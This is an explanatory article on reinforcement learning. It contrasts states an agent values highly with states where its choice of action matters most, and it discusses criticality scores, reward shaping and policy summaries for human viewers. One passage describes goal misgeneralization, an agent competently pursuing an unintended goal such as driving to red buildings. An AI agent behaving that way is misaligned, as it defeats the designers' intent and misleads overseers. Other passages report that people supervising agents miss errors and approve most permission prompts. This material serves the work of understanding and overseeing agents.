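# High-value states and decision-critical states in explaining agent behavior

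## Two ways in which a state can matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. A trained agent's rule for choosing actions is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network, where people can't read it directly. One common way to explain an agent is therefore to show a person how it behaves in a few situations.

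An explanation of an agent's behavior can show the situations that the agent rates as very good or very bad, or those in which its choice of action most affects the outcome. For example, a driver on an empty road two minutes from home is in a very good situation, but little depends on what she does next. Her next action matters much more when she is behind a car that brakes hard.

### States, actions and values

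A state is the situation an agent is in when it chooses an action. A car's state might be its speed, its lane and the positions of nearby cars, and its actions might be to hold speed, brake or steer left. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The rule can be random, as when a driver in a given state holds her speed half the time and eases off the other half.

After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer has attached to what happened. The drive home might earn 10 for arriving, lose a little for every minute on the road and lose a lot for a collision. The return is the total reward from some point onward, and later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

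return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

Traffic is unpredictable and the policy may be random, so the driver cannot know her return in advance. She can only have an expectation of it. The state value, V(s), is the return expected from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the return expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set these two beside a third quantity, the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice:

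A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose that on the empty road holding speed has an action value of 9.0 and easing off has 8.8. If the driver does each half the time, V is 8.9 and the two advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, because V is the average of the action values under the same weights. If she starts taking the better action every time on this stretch, V rises to 9.0, the advantage of holding speed falls to zero and that of easing off becomes −0.2. So for an agent that always takes its best action, no advantage is positive, and the size of each negative one is how much value the agent would lose by taking that action instead.

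A state's value depends on both the state and the agent's policy. The same empty road is worth less to a driver who tends to miss her turning. The values inside a trained agent are also only estimates. In many agents, an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates the values, having learned them from the agent's own experience and the rewards the designer specified. Either the experience or the rewards can be a poor guide to what people care about.

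### Four states

Take an agent that always chooses its best action, and four states in which it has three actions to choose from.

| State | Action values Q(s,a) | State value V(s) | Advantages A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success nearly assured | 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 | 9.0 | 0, −0.1, −0.2 |
| B: one right action | 6, −6, −6 | 6 | 0, −12, −12 |
| C: one wrong action | 6, 6, −6 | 6 | 0, 0, −12 |
| D: failure nearly assured | −8.8, −8.9, −9.0 | −8.8 | 0, −0.1, −0.2 |

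In state A, the driver is on the empty road near home. In state B, the car ahead is braking hard, and only an immediate stop will prevent a collision. In state C, a truck is overtaking on the left, so she may hold her speed or slow down but must not change lanes. In state D, the car is skidding and will end up in the ditch whatever she does. States like D also occur in experiments. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) used a highway simulator in which the agent could only steer and the surrounding traffic was slower than its own car, so the agent often reached positions from which a crash was inevitable.

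Ranking the four states by value puts A first and D last, with B and C tied in the middle. In both A and D, the worst possible choice lowers the value by only 0.2, and the advantages are identical, so the decision matters equally little in each. In B and C, a wrong choice lowers it by 12. If someone with room for two clips chose the states with the highest and lowest values, they would show A and D and leave out B and C, the two states in which the agent could have made a serious mistake.

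The two properties are independent, because a state's value depends on how high its action values are, while the importance of the choice depends on how far apart they are. A state can therefore have both. For example, adding 10 to every action value in B gives 16, 4 and 4. B then has a higher value than A, and its best action is still 12 better than the others.

A state whose value is extreme is called a high-value state if the extreme is good and a low-value state if it is bad. In a decision-critical state, or critical state, the outcome depends strongly on which action the agent takes. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, describe it as a state where the choice of action dramatically changes the potential for success or failure. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement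 Learning*, illustrate the idea with a driving lesson. As the student approaches an obstacle, the teacher tells her to watch out, which signals that her choice matters, but doesn't say whether to slow down or turn the wheel. Authors use "critical" for both kinds of state. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), for example, apply it to states of very high or very low reward in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the definition of "critical" varies across the eight works it lists under that heading.

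Spielberg and Azaria also built a small shooting game in which the agent fires one bullet at a moving target, for a reward of 1 if it hits and −1 if it misses. Bullet and target both move by fixed rules, so nothing the agent does after firing affects the result. They therefore treat every state before the shot as fully critical and every state after it as not critical at all. The state just after a well-aimed shot has the highest value in the game, even though it is not critical.

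A similar distinction appears inside a trained network. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate outputs for the state value and the advantages, reasoning that an agent needs to know how good every state is but needs to compare actions only in some. They trained it on Atari games, including the racing game Enduro, and computed which parts of the screen each output was most sensitive to. The value output responded to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage output responded to very little on the screen when the road ahead was clear, but became sensitive to it when a car was immediately in front. This is only an illustration from two frames of one game, but *CARL* (2025) reports a similar unevenness for language-model agents, with over half of the states having almost no effect on the outcome.

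All of this depends on which actions count as available. When Huang and colleagues describe an empty highway as a place where the choice does not matter, they are considering small adjustments to speed or steering. If the available actions include steering sharply toward the barrier, the empty highway has one terrible action and resembles state C.

### Why the rule for selecting states matters

Nobody can look at everything an agent might do. Huang and colleagues start from this point, and in their driving study they recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy and showed participants ten critical states from each. Playing back whole runs does not help much, as Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS*, because long recordings are mostly dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and viewers may give up early or lose focus and miss the states that matter. Amir and Amir treat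 the viewer's time as a fixed budget, which in their Pac-Man experiments was five clips of 40 steps each, drawn from fifty simulated games. A short selection of this kind is called a policy summary.

When a summary can show only a limited number of states, the rule for choosing them determines what the viewer can learn. Amir and Amir give the example of a summary in which a self-driving car cruises along a highway without interruption. The footage is genuine, but it shows state A several times over, and a person who has watched it still has very little idea what the car does when another driver cuts into its lane.

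*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an experiment that measured how much the rule can change people's conclusions. It used the game Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then a river. The researchers trained three agents of very different ability. The first was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. The second saw cars from so far away that it crossed the road too cautiously and took longer, and it averaged level 2.0. The third was penalized so heavily for drowning that it would not enter the river and never left level 1. The researchers recruited 82 people online and analyzed the answers of 77. Each participant watched clips of all three agents under six of eleven selection rules, then rated how good each agent was.

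The researchers measured the mismatch between these ratings and the agents' real scores on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. When the clips showed only local peaks in the agent's state value, people judged the well-tuned agent fairly well, at 0.27, and the far-sighted one about as badly as the scale allows, at 0.95. With clips from local low points, the figures were 0.56 and 0.48, respectively. Seeing only good moments led people to overrate the mediocre agent, while seeing only bad moments led them to underrate the strong one. No rule for choosing clips gave people a correct picture of all three agents.

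Because participants saw the agents side by side, they may have compared them rather than rated each one, so the researchers ran a second analysis of relative standing alone. The differences between selection rules remained large. Participants who watched clips of the states an agent visited most often ordered the agents almost perfectly by who could reach advanced levels, but badly (0.73, again out of 1) by who needed help. Perhaps most worrying, the selection rule had no significant effect on how sure people were of their answers, so those who had watched misleading clips were about as confident as everybody else.

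Selecting critical states does not guarantee that summaries will show which agent is better either. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises the possibility that two agents act alike in the states that matter most to both but differ elsewhere. Their summaries could then look much the same even though one agent is far better overall.

These experiments are several years old and used games and simulators, but the shortage of attention persists with newer agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it works. In the first of three studies, each with twelve participants, person and agent together got the task wrong in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes and ten of twelve at working out the savings from an aquarium pass.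 One participant believed an entry in the log that put three items in the shopping cart, when the browser showed two. Full listings were too long to check, while high-level summaries could hide the step that had gone wrong. With a display the researchers then designed to address these problems, people found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than users of the older display were. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were so few participants.

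Frequent requests for approval may also wear down reviewers' attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about Anthropic's programming agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so careful reviewers would also have approved most of them, and the announcement is arguing for a mode with fewer prompts. Still, a reviewer who approves 97% of prompts would do better to focus on the few steps where a refusal would change the outcome.

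### Trust and goals

People usually examine an agent's behavior to answer one of two practical questions. The first is how far to trust it. According to Huang and colleagues, a person who trusts a robot too little interferes unnecessarily and loses much of its benefit, while a person who trusts it too much relies on it in situations it cannot handle, and somebody may get hurt. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an agent and how reliable the agent is. Critical states seem to be the natural evidence for calibrating trust, because behavior in a state like B distinguishes an agent that has learned the right action from one that has not, while behavior in a state like A hardly does.

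The second question is whether the agent pursues the goal its designers intended. An agent can do well throughout training and then, in new conditions, competently pursue a wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Suppose a delivery car trained only on routes that ended at a red building. It may have learned to deliver parcels, or it may have learned to drive to red buildings. Footage of it braking safely in traffic cannot show which, because both goals require safe braking. It would be much more informative to find that the car assigns a very high value to being parked outside a red fire station, or to see which way it turns at a critical state, such as a junction with the fire station to the left and the customer to the right.

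## Picking out states by how good or bad they are

Anyone with access to an agent's critic can list the agent's high-value and low-value states by running the agent, recording the critic's estimate of V(s) at every step, and sorting the states by that estimate. The list then runs from the states where the critic predicts the most future reward to those where it predicts the least. If the delivery car had learned to drive to red buildings, fire stations might appear near the top.

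### What the values reflect

A value is a single number, so the list doesn't show what made a state good or bad. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tries to find this out for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output is in effect the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for time. The researchers traced that output to things on the screen by raising the activations in one hidden layer step by step from zero to their actual levels and adding up how much each one changed the value. These contributions sum to the difference between the state's value and the value with those activations at zero. The researchers call positive contributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news". Coins were usually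 good news and enemies bad news.

They then checked whether the objects found this way affected the agent's play. When they edited the network's weights to remove its response to saws, the agent lost 12.76% of 10,000 test levels to saws, up from 0.37%, while failures caused by left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%. So the agent did use what the attributions had identified, but it also had other ways to detect saws, since the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them when they were made completely invisible. The network's design also made it more likely that features found through the value output would affect the agent's actions. The value and action outputs share every layer except the last, so a feature that feeds one is likely to feed the other. There is less reason to expect this when the actor and the critic are separate networks.

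A single piece of good or bad news can mislead. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value, but the second makes the wall look like bad news even though it doesn't harm the agent.

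A critic may also need information that is irrelevant to choosing the best action. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two game levels with different backgrounds. The reward is 24 steps away in the first and 50 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 would be worth 7.9 at the start of the first level and 6.1 at the start of the second. The critic can predict this difference by learning to assign a higher value to black backgrounds than to blue ones. Its list of high-value states would then be full of black backgrounds, and a viewer could easily and wrongly conclude that the agent prefers them.

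### Rewards that reorder the list

The order of the list also depends on details of the training reward that need not affect behavior at all. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A car that earns its main reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it first gets home, so the designer might also pay it a point for every mile of progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ(s), called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its reward

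γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On a drive through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains depends on where the drive starts and not on anything the driver does. If Q′, V′ and A′ are the quantities under the new reward, then

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)
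V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
A′(s,a) = A(s,a)

The course notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in 2025, prove the first two lines for every policy, so they hold for mediocre agents as well as the best one. The third follows by subtraction. Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

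The point per mile fits this form if Φ(s) is minus the number of miles left and there is no discounting. Suppose state A, the empty road, is 2 miles from home and state B, where the car ahead is braking hard, is 12 miles from home. The table also includes a second potential, equal to the original state value.

| State | Original action values | With a point per mile | With Φ(s) = V(s) | Highest minus lowest |
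|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: success nearly assured | 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 | 11.0, 10.9, 10.8 | 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.2 in every case |
| B: one right action | 6, −6, −6 | 18, 6, 6 | 0, −12, −12 | 12 in every case |

Originally, A has a higher value than B, 9 against 6. With the mileage bonus, B has the higher value, 18 against 11, because the driver in B has ten more miles of bonuses to collect than she would in A. She drives exactly as before, and a mistake in B still lowers her return by 12. With the second potential, every state has a value of zero, so the states can't be ranked by value.

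The cancellation works only if the designer adds the remaining bonuses wherever a drive ends. A crash 12 miles from home cuts off 12 points of future bonuses, so the designer must add those 12 points at the crash. Otherwise the penalty for crashing would be 12 points larger than before, and the differences between the actions in B would grow.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ with one that receives none but starts with Φ added to its action values. The two make the same updates at every step, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable throughout training. But their action values differ by Φ(s) in every state s, so their lists of high-value states could look quite different.

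The values are still correct about how much reward the agent expects. The driver with the mileage bonus, for example, can expect 18 points from B. A developer who knows the potential can also add it back before ranking the states. But the states at either end of the list are not necessarily the ones that shape the agent's behavior.

### How much of a value an agent needs

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) starts from the simplest kind of shaping, which shifts the value of every state by the same amount. In a task that never ends, adding (1 − γ)c to every reward adds c to every value and leaves the advantages unchanged. With γ at 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step raises every value by 10, so the value of state D, where the car is skidding, goes from −8.8 to 1.2. The sign of a value therefore doesn't show whether the agent is in trouble.

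They conclude that only differences in value matter for control, so they built a critic that estimates how much better one state is than another, without estimating the value of either. They used it in place of the usual critic in PPO, a standard algorithm for training an actor and a critic together, and ran the new version ten times on each of 49 Atari games. It scored higher than ordinary PPO on 30 of the games but far lower on some others. In Centipede, for example, it averaged 1,226 points against ordinary PPO's 4,386. The results still show that agents can learn to play well without a critic that estimates absolute values.

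The claim that "only differences matter" needs some care. Adding the same amount to every state's value leaves the ranking unchanged, and a critic that knows the differences between states can still rank them. But shaping with a potential that varies from state to state changes those differences, as when the mileage bonus turned A's lead of 3 over B into a deficit of 7. Only the differences between actions in the same state are unchanged by every potential. A difference between two states is relevant to a decision only when the agent can choose which of them to enter, and then only together with the rewards it would collect on the way.

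Wang and colleagues' network makes the same division, with separate outputs for state value and advantages. The agent needs only the advantages to choose an action. The state values are for training, which updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next and so depends on good estimates in every state.

The two quantities can also differ greatly in size. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value was about 15 for an agent with an ordinary single-output network, while the average action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, was about 0.04. A critic could therefore be accurate to within 1% and still have errors several times larger than the average gap. The small gap doesn't show that decisions in Seaquest rarely matter, because it is an average over all the states the agent visited, and with 18 actions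 available, the second-best may often be nearly equivalent to the best.

Anyone who reads values out of such a network should also check how it combines its two outputs. Adding a constant to the value output and subtracting it from every advantage gives the same action values, so the designers fixed the split by making the advantages average to zero over all actions. The value output then equals the unweighted average of the action values, not the value of the action the agent will take. The true state value is 6 in both B and C, but the value output would be −2 for B, with action values of 6, −6 and −6, and 2 for C, with 6, 6 and −6.

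### Why a good decision can leave the value unchanged

Instead of sorting the states, a viewer could plot the value over the course of a run and look for the moments when it jumps. This seems a natural way to find important decisions, but it can miss them completely. If neither the agent nor its environment behaves randomly, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

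V(sₜ) = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

With no discounting and no reward on this step, the values before and after it are equal. In state B, the value is 6 before the driver brakes. She brakes and avoids the collision, and the value is still 6 because the critic's estimate already accounted for her braking. Either of the other actions would have lowered the value to −6, but her decision to brake doesn't show up on the plot.

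When an agent acts randomly, a good decision clearly raises the state value, but the rise shrinks as the agent improves. If a driver brakes in B only half the time, the value of B is 0, and braking raises it by 6. If she brakes nine times in ten, the value of B is 4.8, and braking raises it by only 1.2.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give a formula that accounts for everything else that can move the value. They treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature". Luck on a given step is then the value of the state that nature picks, minus the average value of the states it could have picked. They show that the return of a run is the value of its first state, plus the discounted effects of the agent's actions (the advantages), plus the discounted effects of luck. For a single step without discounting, their equations give

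V(s′) − V(s) = A(s,a) + luck − reward

For an agent that always takes its best action, the advantage is zero, and every change in value is due to luck or reward. Suppose a driver is following another car that brakes hard one time in ten. If it brakes, she is in state B, worth 6, and if it doesn't, she is on a clear road worth 9. Her value beforehand is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. When the other car brakes, the value drops by 2.7, which counts as luck because she doesn't control other drivers. She then makes the decision that the whole drive depends on, and the value stays at 6 because she takes the best action.

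The reward term has a minus sign, which can confuse viewers. Just before the driver arrives, her value is close to 10. When she arrives and collects the 10 points, no points remain, so the value falls to zero. In a game with many separate rewards, a dip in the value may only mean that the agent has just collected a reward.

With discounting, an agent's value estimate rises smoothly as the reward gets closer in a run without surprises. Hilton and colleagues saw this curve when they trained a CoinRun agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, and they took it as a sign that the agent had memorized how many steps were left in each. Two agents trained this way finished nearly all of those 100 levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. The smooth curve came from familiarity with the levels and wasn't evidence of general skill at the game.

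Sudden jumps in value can also be errors by the critic. Hilton and colleagues searched their main agent's runs for steps that turned out much better or worse than the critic predicted. In one case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. In another, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

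Most real agents do not meet the strict conditions for a flat curve. The CoinRun agent picks its actions partly at random, and unlucky picks contributed to many of the failures the researchers examined. An unlucky pick has a negative advantage, so a perfect critic's value would drop when it happened. A value curve can therefore help find an agent's errors, even though it doesn't reveal many of the agent's best decisions.

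### Doorways and intermediate goals

Researchers also single out states by their position on the agent's routes, rather than by their value or criticality. A bottleneck state is one that an agent must usually pass through to get from one region to another, such as a doorway between two rooms. According to Karino and colleagues, researchers can find bottleneck states by looking for states that agents visit often when moving between regions, states on the border between clusters in a map of the environment, or states that are common in successful runs and rare in failed ones. Bottleneck states are useful as subgoals when an agent is learning a long task.

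Karino and colleagues point out that a bottleneck need not be critical, because an agent that takes a wrong step there may be able to retrace its path. Their test maze has a column of cliffs down the middle with a single gap. The gap is a bottleneck, and it is also critical because a step up or down from it ends the run in failure. If walls replaced the cliffs, the gap would still be a bottleneck, but a wrong step would delay the agent by only a move or two.

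Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a related notion, the strategic state, for explaining a trained agent. Their method, SSX, first finds the most likely route between each pair of states under the agent's policy. It groups states that the agent can easily reach from one another. It then picks the states in each group that lie on the most routes to other groups, preferring states that are far apart. In a grid of four rooms with the goal in one corner, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. When one of a room's two doors led directly to the goal room, SSX picked that door first.

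Strategic states in SSX differ from bottlenecks because methods for finding bottlenecks typically use random walks, whereas SSX follows the agent's own policy. A door that the agent never uses can therefore be a bottleneck without being a strategic state. SSX does not use values, but it needs a simulator of the agent's behavior. In games with too many states to list, it considers only those within a few moves of a starting point.

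Luss and colleagues also compared strategic states with critical ones, which they identified by their Q-range, the highest action value in a state minus the lowest. They trained two agents on a small version of Pac-Man. One earned reward for eating all the food and lost some for eating the power pill. The other earned reward for eating the ghost, which it could do only after eating the pill. For the food-eating agent, the states with a large Q-range had Pac-Man right beside the pill, where eating it would lose reward. For the hunting agent, they had Pac-Man close to the ghost, which might eat him. The researchers object that these are not states an agent should aim for. The strategic states looked more like steps in a plan, with the first agent clearing food and the second closing in on the ghost after taking the pill.

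The comparison uses only a few examples, and the Q-range was not designed to meet the standard applied to it. Luss and colleagues also ran a user study, but it compared SSX with VIPER, which summarizes a policy as a set of rules. After removing apparent duplicates, they had 32 responses. Participants saw ten explanations of each type and said which of the two Pac-Man agents each one described. They were right significantly more often with SSX, and they marked fewer than 5% of its explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's. The study did not test states chosen by Q-range. Those states might have helped participants tell the agents apart if they had also seen which action the agent took, since the food-eating agent avoids the pill and the hunting agent needs it.

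## Measuring how much the choice of action matters

Researchers use several scores to find decision-critical states, including the Q-range, which Luss and colleagues compared with their strategic states. Each score compares the actions available in a single state, so most require estimates for actions the agent did not take.

Measuring how much the choice of action matters requires considering actions the agent does not take. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in a given state, so its state value equals the value of that action, and the action's advantage is zero. Even if a bad driver always changes lanes in B, her state value there is −6 and the advantage of changing lanes is zero. For the good driver, B differs from A in the advantages of the alternative actions, which are −12 in B and no worse than −0.2 in A.

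Critics are often least reliable about these alternatives, because they learn from what the agent has tried, and a well-trained agent has little recent experience of its worst options. Some critics estimate only the values of states, not actions. For these, Huang and colleagues suggest trying each action for one step and estimating its value from the outcome. This usually requires a simulator, and the critic must still estimate the values of states that the agent may seldom visit.

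### Six scores for four states

The Q-range is the simplest score:

Q-range = highest Q(s,a) − lowest Q(s,a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used this formula to decide when a trained agent should advise a beginner. They credit it to Clouse's (1996) thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, in which a learner asked for help when it was unsure what to do. Clouse used the range of the learner's own action values as a proxy for its confidence, so a narrow range was a reason to ask for advice. Torrey and Taylor instead computed the range from the teacher's fully trained values and treated a wide range as a reason to give advice. In a half-trained agent, a narrow range may mean either that the choice is unimportant or that the agent has not yet learned why it is important.

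Huang and colleagues compare the best action with a random one:

best minus mean = highest Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a)

Karino and colleagues use the variance of the action values, which they derive from the uncertainty of the return. Suppose the driver in B picks one of her three actions at random. Her return is uncertain partly because of her pick and partly because of the traffic she meets afterwards. Karino and colleagues define the importance of a state as the part of this uncertainty that disappears once the pick is known:

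variance of the return − average variance of the return after each action = variance of Q(s,a) over the actions

The left side requires the full spread of possible returns, which most critics do not estimate, while the right side requires only the action values. Karino and colleagues give every action equal weight, so actions the agent never takes count as much as the one it takes most often.

The action gap, which Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), introduced for problems with two actions, is

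action gap = highest Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a)

The other two scores depend on π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One of them, policy entropy, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

entropy = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

The policy's entropy at a state is zero if the agent always takes the same action there and ln 3, or about 1.10, if it takes each of three actions equally often. Huang and colleagues treat a state as critical if its entropy is low, reasoning that an agent with a strong preference for a few actions must consider the choice important. The other score is a weighted variance, in which each action counts in proportion to π(a|s). Spielberg and Azaria (2022) propose it in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* as a refinement of their own definition of criticality, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with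 the variability of the expected return across actions.

The last two scores require a policy with some randomness. For entropy, the table uses a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ is 1. For the weighted variance, it uses a policy that takes one of the best actions 98% of the time and each of the other two actions 1% of the time.

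| Score | A: success nearly assured | B: one right action | C: one wrong action | D: failure nearly assured | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-range | 0.2 | 12 | 12 | 0.2 | Loss from the worst possible choice |
| Best minus mean | 0.1 | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | Average loss from choosing at random |
| Variance, equal weights | 0.007 | 32 | 32 | 0.007 | Uncertainty that a random choice adds to the outcome |
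| Action gap | 0.1 | 12 | 0 | 0.1 | Loss from taking the second-best action |
| Policy entropy (low means critical) | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.10 | How evenly the agent spreads its choices |
| Variance, weighted by the policy | 0.0005 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.0005 | Uncertainty that the agent's own randomness adds to the outcome |

Each score is the same for A and D, although one is the best of the four states and the other the worst. The scores differ mainly for C, where the driver may do anything except change lanes.

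B and C have the same Q-range because the worst action is 12 below the best in both. They also have the same equal-weight variance, because in each state one action differs from two equal ones, and variance doesn't depend on whether that action is better or worse. Best minus mean separates them because it equals 12 times the share of bad actions, which is two thirds in B and one third in C. The higher score for B fits Huang and colleagues' description of a critical state as one where a few actions have high values and most have mediocre or low ones. The action gap in C is zero, lower than on the empty road, because two actions tie for best. The action gap is therefore a poor way to find states where an agent must avoid a single disastrous action.

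With only two actions, the first four scores rank states in the same order. If the two action values differ by g, the Q-range and the action gap are both g, best minus mean is g/2, and the equal-weight variance is g²/4. So the choice among these scores affects the ranking only when there are at least three actions, as there are in nearly every game and simulator in this literature.

The best score depends on what the viewer wants to know. B is a better test than C of whether an agent has learned anything, because an agent that picks actions at random gets B right one time in three and C right two times in three. A viewer worried about rare disasters needs to see both, which is a reason to prefer the Q-range.

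### Scores that depend on the agent's own randomness

Entropy is practical because it needs only the agent's action probabilities, not a critic. However, those probabilities depend on how much randomness is left in the policy after training, as well as on what is at stake. If the temperature in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, the agent would hold its speed on the empty road almost every time, because even a difference of 0.1 is large compared with 0.01. The entropy of A would fall to about zero, the same as in B, while C would stay at 0.69 because two of its actions are equally good. The empty road would look as critical as the emergency, and the state with the overtaking truck would look the least critical. At a temperature of 100, all four states would have an entropy of about 1.10.

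Huang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce almost deterministic policies, for which every state counts as critical under the entropy measure. They therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step. This gives an agent a reason to act randomly where its choice makes little difference and purposefully where it makes a large one.

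Even then, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus in ways unrelated to how much the choice of action matters. One way is through action clipping, in which the simulator cuts off commands beyond a limit. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as a 1, a policy can have high entropy by spreading its commands between 1 and 5, even though the car turns its wheel fully every time.

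Spielberg and Azaria weight the variance so that an empty road does not count as critical just because the driver could swerve into a wall. Weighting each action by its probability removes most of the effect of the swerve, because she is very unlikely to make it. But the weighting also removes most of the effect of serious mistakes that the agent has learned to avoid. Advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, so the weighted variance is equal to

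Σ π(a|s) A(s,a)²

which is the average squared advantage of the actions the agent actually takes. In B, it is 32 for a driver who picks at random, about 2.8 for one who brakes 98% of the time, and zero for one who always brakes. For a deterministic agent it is zero everywhere, for the same reason that the advantage of the chosen action is.

This is hard to reconcile with another of Spielberg and Azaria's examples. They argue that a state can become more critical as a player improves, because an opening for a three-point shot matters more to a professional basketball player than to a novice, who will probably miss. That is plausible if criticality depends on how much the player's options differ in value, but a professional who always takes the shot has a weighted variance of zero. The score is useful for finding states in which an agent's remaining randomness hurts its performance, but it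 becomes less useful for finding critical states as the agent becomes more consistent.

### Using the scores to speed up learning

Three sets of experiments tested whether treating critical states differently helps a learning agent. Each involved a scarce resource, such as advice or safe opportunities to explore, and compared allocating it by criticality with a simpler method.

Torrey and Taylor gave a teacher in Pac-Man a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The teacher could either give advice in the first 1,000 states the student met or save it for states whose Q-range exceeded a threshold. Saving the advice worked slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for every pairing of teacher and student. The comparison is also slightly biased toward saving, because the researchers tried ten thresholds for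 each teacher and reported the best one.

Students generally learned even faster when they announced their next action and the teacher gave advice only if the state was important and the action was wrong. Advice about a critical state is wasted on a student that would already choose the right action. A person's attention may be wasted in the same way, since critical states that an agent handles correctly can have the same Q-range as ones it handles badly.

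Karino and colleagues used their variance score to decide when an agent should explore. A learning agent has to try actions that do not look best, but trying one at the edge of a cliff, for example, is likely to end the run. They defined critical states as the 10% of states with the highest variance. In those states, their agent took the action that currently looked best 95% of the time, and it explored more freely elsewhere.

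The method was tested in the maze with a column of cliffs, a grid of 121 cells. The agent starts in one corner and must pass through the single gap in the cliffs to reach the opposite corner. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for stepping onto a cliff. After training, the variance was highest in the gap, as expected. The comparison agent took random actions about as often overall, but without regard to the state. Over 100 runs of each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path was 22,815 for the comparison agent and 6,450 for the agent using the variance.

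Because the maze suits the method so well, the researchers also tried two harder tasks, with 25 runs of each method. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, their agent scored higher than the comparison agent after the first 50,000 of 2 million steps. In Walker2d, where a simulated pair of legs learns to walk, it led only after more than 700,000 steps. One comparison agent in Walker2d increased how often it chose the action it rated best by the same amount, but did so at arbitrary moments, and it performed worse. This suggests that the benefit depended on being cautious in the right states.

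In some Walker2d runs but not others, the agent's score also rose sharply soon after its ten highest-variance states began to resemble those at the end of training. The researchers compare this to getting the knack of a task, but it could simply mean that an agent's estimates become accurate at about the time it learns to walk.

Karino and colleagues also judged the states by eye. In Breakout, the high-variance frames showed the ball close to the paddle, when the agent had to move toward the ball or miss it. The variance was low in a frame where the ball was also near but the paddle would return it whatever the agent did next. The results are sensible, but the researchers chose and interpreted the frames themselves.

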